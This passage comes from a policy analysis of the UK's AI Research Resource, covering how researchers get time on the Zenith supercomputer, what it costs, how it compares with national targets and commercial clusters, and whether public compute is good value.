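| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms developing AI products | 20,000 GPU hours over three months |
| AI Open Access | Large scientific projects | 1.4 million GPU hours over six or twelve months |
| Cloud pilot | Small and medium-sized firms | £400,000 of commercial cloud computing |

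The Gateway is the easiest way to get time on the AIRR. Under the rules in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a member of staff checks whether a project uses AI in a new way, who would benefit and how it supports government priorities. Staff sort applications into three tiers and share out time every two weeks, starting with the top tier and favouring people who have not used the AIRR before. If there isn't enough time for everyone, they choose partly by lottery. Successful applicants should get access about a month after applying.

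AI Open Access awards start at 50,000 GPU hours. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* requires each applicant to review up to five other applications, and anyone who misses the deadline is disqualified. Reviewers never score applications that compete directly with their own, so they gain nothing by giving others low scores. The government can pause the winning projects if it needs the machine for something more urgent.

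Two public bodies, the AI Security Institute and Sovereign AI (a government fund that invests in start-ups), each have their own share of the AIRR and decide how to use it.

Universities get computing time without contributing any money, but subsidy rules require firms to put some of their own money into their projects. In a small firm's industrial research project, free computing can make up at most 70% of the cost. If the award is worth £14,000, the firm must spend at least £6,000 on things like staff and software. The limit for a large company testing a near-finished product is 25%, so it would have to spend at least £42,000 to get the same award.

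On 15 October 2026 UKRI removed Dawn from the Gateway and added Zenith. The government's *AI Research Resource* page now names only Isambard-AI and Zenith. Dawn may still be running older projects, but new Gateway applicants get Zenith instead, so the peak speed available to them at Cambridge has risen only about 1.7 times at 16-bit precision.

### Running software on Zenith

A new user accepts an online invitation, sets up two-step login and waits for staff to confirm the account. Zenith has no shared set of Python packages, so users install their own, including a version of PyTorch built for AMD chips. PyTorch users rarely have to change much else.

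Researchers with their own C++ or Fortran programs have more to do, because they must rebuild the programs with AMD's compilers and translate any parts written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. The University of Cambridge warns that the computers people log in to have different processors from Zenith's, so it is safest to do this on Zenith itself. Even testing code interactively uses GPU hours, so a team new to AMD chips could use up part of a small award before its research begins.

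### What 10,000 GPU hours can do

RETFound, an AI model that helps to diagnose eye diseases, gives an idea of what a Gateway award makes possible. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital trained it on 1.6 million retinal images. DSIT (2025) reports in its evidence for the roadmap that the training took 8 to 16 Nvidia A100 chips about a month, or roughly 5,800 to 11,500 GPU hours.

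According to DSIT, the team managed even that only by shrinking the images from 1,000 pixels across to 128, which discards 98% of the pixels and could hide small signs of disease.

In theory, each of Zenith's chips is about eight times as fast as an A100 at 16-bit precision. A Gateway award would run one eight-GPU node for 52 days and provide perhaps 7 to 14 times the computing used in the original training. That would allow noticeably sharper images. Full-size images, however, have 61 times as many pixels and would probably need at least 61 times the computing, so the team would have to apply for a larger award to use them.

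### Time on the National Compute Resource

The National Compute Resource (NCR), which paid for more than half of Zenith, is meant for all kinds of research, including work that does not involve AI. Under UKRI's *Application form for host sites*, the agency keeps control of who can use the machines and lets each host university allocate only about 5% of the computing time.

UKRI planned services to help people in particular research communities apply, but it does not appear to have published a separate way to apply for NCR time on Zenith by early December. A historian who wants to analyse digital archives without AI could therefore find that Zenith is meant for her but that she has no obvious way to apply. The University of Birmingham (2026) began letting its own staff test its NCR machine in October and expects full service from April 2027.

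In the same document, UKRI offered up to £9.5 million for each system, plus up to £2 million a year for five years for running costs (power, staff and user support). The total of up to £19.5 million is close to the £20 million UKRI contributed to Zenith, so about half of that contribution may be for running costs.

### Cambridge's place in the national total

The twentyfold expansion of the AIRR and the 420-exaflop goal are the same target, since DSIT plans to go from 21 "AI exaflops" in 2025 to 420 by 2030. DSIT does not state the precision, but the starting figure matches Isambard-AI's 8-bit peak with sparsity. The table therefore uses that measure, except that Dawn's figure excludes sparsity.

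| System | GPUs | Peak 8-bit exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 1,024 | 1.7 |
| Zenith | 576 | 5.8 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 21 |
| AIRR target for 2030 | not stated | 420 |
| xAI's Memphis cluster, as first built in 2024 | 100,000 | about 396 |

The AIRR's two current machines provide about 27 exaflops, or 6% of the target. Zenith accounts for about 1.4% of the target if the AIRR can use all of it. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has more than nine times as many GPUs as Zenith, though Zenith's are newer and faster.

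The government's total target for computing power in 2030 is only slightly more than one American company, xAI, had in a single cluster in Memphis in 2024. At full capacity, that cluster could do a year of Zenith's work in less than a week. Leading AI companies have since built far larger clusters.

The budget for the target also looks tight. DSIT has promised over £1 billion, or about £2.5 million for each exaflop still to come. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or nearly £11 million per exaflop, and Zenith cost about £6 million per exaflop. The price would have to fall by more than half from Zenith's level. It may well do so by 2029, when DSIT expects to spend over £300 million. The government could also make the target easier to meet by counting 4-bit calculations, since it has not specified what precision the target uses.

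Part of the increase will come from rented computers. DSIT said in January that it had set aside up to £250 million for cloud capacity. If the rental lasts only a few years, the government will have to renew it or the AIRR will shrink.

The planned supercomputer in Edinburgh is a separate project, with a budget of up to £750 million. It will replace ARCHER2, the national machine for scientific simulation, and will also run AI. DSIT planned to open it in 2027, but EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre that will run it, now expects the service to begin in the first quarter of 2028. The builders have completed the building's frame, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). EPCC won't know the full specification until it has finished buying the computer, so nobody can yet compare its speed with Zenith's.

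The delay could leave a gap of more than a year between the end of ARCHER2's service, which UKRI had advertised as November 2026, and the arrival of its replacement. Unless UKRI extends the service, climate scientists and engineers will have to move their simulations to smaller machines.

### Does research lack computing power?

The government's argument for paying for the new computing power depends on four claims: that a shortage of computing power holds back valuable research, that the market will not fix the shortage, that free computing time goes to good projects, and that the machines are big enough to make a difference.

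The evidence of a shortage is mixed. DSIT reported in 2025 that one of UKRI's GPU clusters had been oversubscribed by 350%. RETFound used shrunken images, an example of what researchers give up when they lack computing power. But people request more computing time when it is free, so oversubscription exaggerates how much they need.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that a later evaluation of the AIRR's first phase, carried out by the consultancy London Economics for the business department, found that capacity had been sufficient to meet demand overall. The evaluation also found signs that this was changing as Sovereign AI began to give computing time to start-ups. The new capacity may have arrived at about the right time, but the evaluation does not support the idea that British AI researchers were already waiting for it.

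Some researchers avoid large shared machines even when they could use them. *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources*, from the research computing project SHAREing, describes their use for AI as "surprisingly low". Many researchers apparently prefer to buy weaker computers of their own or rent cloud time. One suggested reason is that most training material from chipmakers assumes the user has the whole computer and full control over it, while users of a machine like Zenith have neither. SHAREing says its evidence is anecdotal, but if it is right, good documentation and patient support staff could help as much as extra GPUs.

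### What the market already offers

Companies already rent GPUs to anyone with a credit card, but DSIT argues that the price is too high for many researchers and small firms. It says a single Nvidia H100 chip can cost up to £36,000.

DSIT calls this the "under-provision of public goods". Economists define a public good as something that many people can use at once and that is hard to stop anyone from using, such as a lighthouse. The knowledge that researchers publish fits this definition, but GPU time does not, because only one person can use a GPU hour and access can be restricted with a password. Anyone can use a better method for detecting eye disease once it is published, so the people who develop it get only part of its value and will probably invest too little in it.

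This is a good reason to subsidise research, but the government could do that by giving researchers money for cloud time. Owning a supercomputer is cheaper than buying cloud time only if people use it heavily. If Zenith's £36 million covered five years of operation, each GPU hour would cost about £1.40 at full use and £2.40 at 60% use. A university team with months of steady work would probably be better off on Zenith, while a start-up that needs 500 GPUs for a week might prefer the cloud.

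The business department is now testing the cloud option. In July 2026, *Cloud access call* (2026) invited small and medium-sized firms to apply for credits to spend with commercial providers. The department planned to choose about twenty projects, so the pilot could cost up to £8 million. Firms had only a week to apply, which favoured those that already had a plan.

Another argument for owning the machines is that a foreign government could cut off access to those abroad. Olson (2026) notes in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that in June the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced AI models. A computer in Bristol or Cambridge would let British researchers keep working on their own models if that happened again.

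The chips in Isambard-AI, Zenith and Dawn all come from American companies. The United States could not easily switch off a machine already in Britain, but it could block the sale of spare parts or a replacement. Buying from several American companies protects Britain if one of them raises its prices or runs out of stock, but offers little protection against a change in American policy. DSIT plans to reserve some of the AIRR for new kinds of chips and to support British firms that design them, which could make Britain less dependent on American suppliers in the long run.

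### Do good projects get the time?

Many projects have received free computing time. In January the government said that Dawn had supported more than 350. According to Salmon, London Economics counted 414 projects at 43 universities across the AIRR. Most users in its survey said the benefits outweighed the trouble of getting access, and about two-fifths said the AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services.

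These numbers do not show how many projects produced something valuable, or how many would have happened anyway. People who have received thousands of pounds' worth of free computing are likely to speak well of it, and "new innovations" could range from a cancer test to slightly faster code. The government has highlighted a few successes from Dawn but does not appear to have published what each of the 350 projects achieved.

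The estimated economic returns are high, but they depend heavily on how many of the benefits would have come about without public machines. A companion report for the business department puts the return on public AI computing at £6 for every £1 spent. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) calculates £8.30 for every £1. If half the benefits in the £6 estimate would have come about anyway, the return falls to £3. The gain would disappear only if that share reached five-sixths, so public computing could be good value even if the estimate is far too high.

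The lotteries offer a better way to find out, because when UKRI picks at random among applications of similar quality, the winners and losers should differ only by chance. Researchers could follow both groups for three years and compare what they publish, patent or sell. The cloud pilot is close to this, since the department expects unsuccessful applicants to take part in its evaluation too. UKRI could do the same with the Gateway at little cost, though a three-month award may be too small to have much effect on a whole research group.

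The selection rules could also exclude some good work. DSIT wants "big bets over small wins" and judges applications partly on whether they support national priorities. A mathematician with an odd idea about how neural networks learn may struggle to link it to the government's industrial strategy. The Gateway's preference for newcomers helps a little, because they do not need a record of earlier awards.

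### Is the scale large enough?

Zenith could supply about 500 full Gateway awards a year if it ran continuously and did no other work. That is a lot of computing for universities. It is far too little to train a model that competes with those of the leading AI companies, but few academic projects need to do that.

The AIRR can meet only a tiny share of national demand. Salmon also reports a forecast by the consultancy Technopolis that puts current demand at 33 to 40 billion hours a year on H100 chips. Isambard-AI and Zenith together could meet less than 0.2% of that. Technopolis separately estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of demand for advanced computing. That figure cannot be a share of the same hours, and it may reflect a survey that probably over-represented people who already used national machines.

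The forecast for 2031 is 1.1 trillion hours, which is hard to believe. Running H100s for that many hours in a year, at 700 watts each, would take about 88 gigawatts of electricity, almost fifteen times the AI data centre capacity that DSIT expects Britain to need by 2030. Newer chips do more with each watt, but they would have to be many times more efficient to make up the difference. Ministers should be wary of using the figure to justify a bigger budget.

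The trade body techUK complained that the planned expansion of the AIRR did not seem to be based on a deeper understanding of the country's needs, including those outside AI. DSIT later partly addressed this by projecting that the public sector could need 20 times the capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. However, DSIT measured that capacity in electricity, so the match with the target of expanding the AIRR twentyfold may be a coincidence.

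Even a twentyfold increase over five years, or about 1.8 times a year, would leave Britain with a smaller share of the world's computing power. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that new chip sales have grown more slowly recently, at about 2.5 times a year. If world capacity grew at that lower rate for five years, it would increase almost a hundredfold, and the AIRR's share would fall by about four-fifths even if the government met its target.

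The machines also age quickly. Dawn entered service in 2023, and by late 2026 new Gateway applicants could no longer request it. According to DSIT's evidence, AI chips improve by 31% a year, so a new chip in 2031 would be almost four times as fast as one of Zenith's. An old supercomputer can still do useful work. RETFound, for example, was trained on A100 chips, which dated from 2020. But at some point the electricity costs more than the results are worth, so the government needs to budget for replacing these machines as well as buying them.

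### The supercomputer and the five data projects

The data projects and the supercomputer have little to do with each other in practice, although the January announcement presented them as parts of one plan to put public data and AI to work.

Matching household records for the energy project does not need a supercomputer. If blocking leaves 100 possible matches for each of 30 million households, an ordinary server making a million comparisons a second would finish all three billion in 50 minutes. More GPUs would not help with the difficult parts, which are getting permission to use the data and dealing with errors in it.

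The AIRR would also be unsuitable for running the finished service, because a discount scheme has to work every winter, on a secure system that its own department controls. Gateway projects must use AI in a new way and finish within three months, and the government can interrupt larger projects.

The legal project could use GPUs if its team wanted to train a language model on legislation and judgments. But the team has decided against building a chatbot, and sending an AI system one section of an Act takes very little computing. The social care platform and the health project have no obvious use for Zenith, because the first publishes statistics and the second mostly needs public bodies to answer each other's questions.

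The weather project is the exception, because the government said it would include supercomputer time. Converting files to a new format takes mainly storage and ordinary processors, but researchers would need a supercomputer to train a forecasting model on years of Met Office data and test whether the new format made any difference. The government has not said which machine researchers will use or how many hours they will get.

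The government plans to bring data and supercomputers together, but not at Cambridge. In January, DSIT said it would link Isambard-AI to a new data facility in Bristol and the next national supercomputer to an existing one in Edinburgh. Researchers could then use large private or sensitive datasets, such as health records, without copying them to their own computers. This would be much more useful to a medical team training a model like RETFound on hospital scans than to an official trying to find people who cannot afford their heating.
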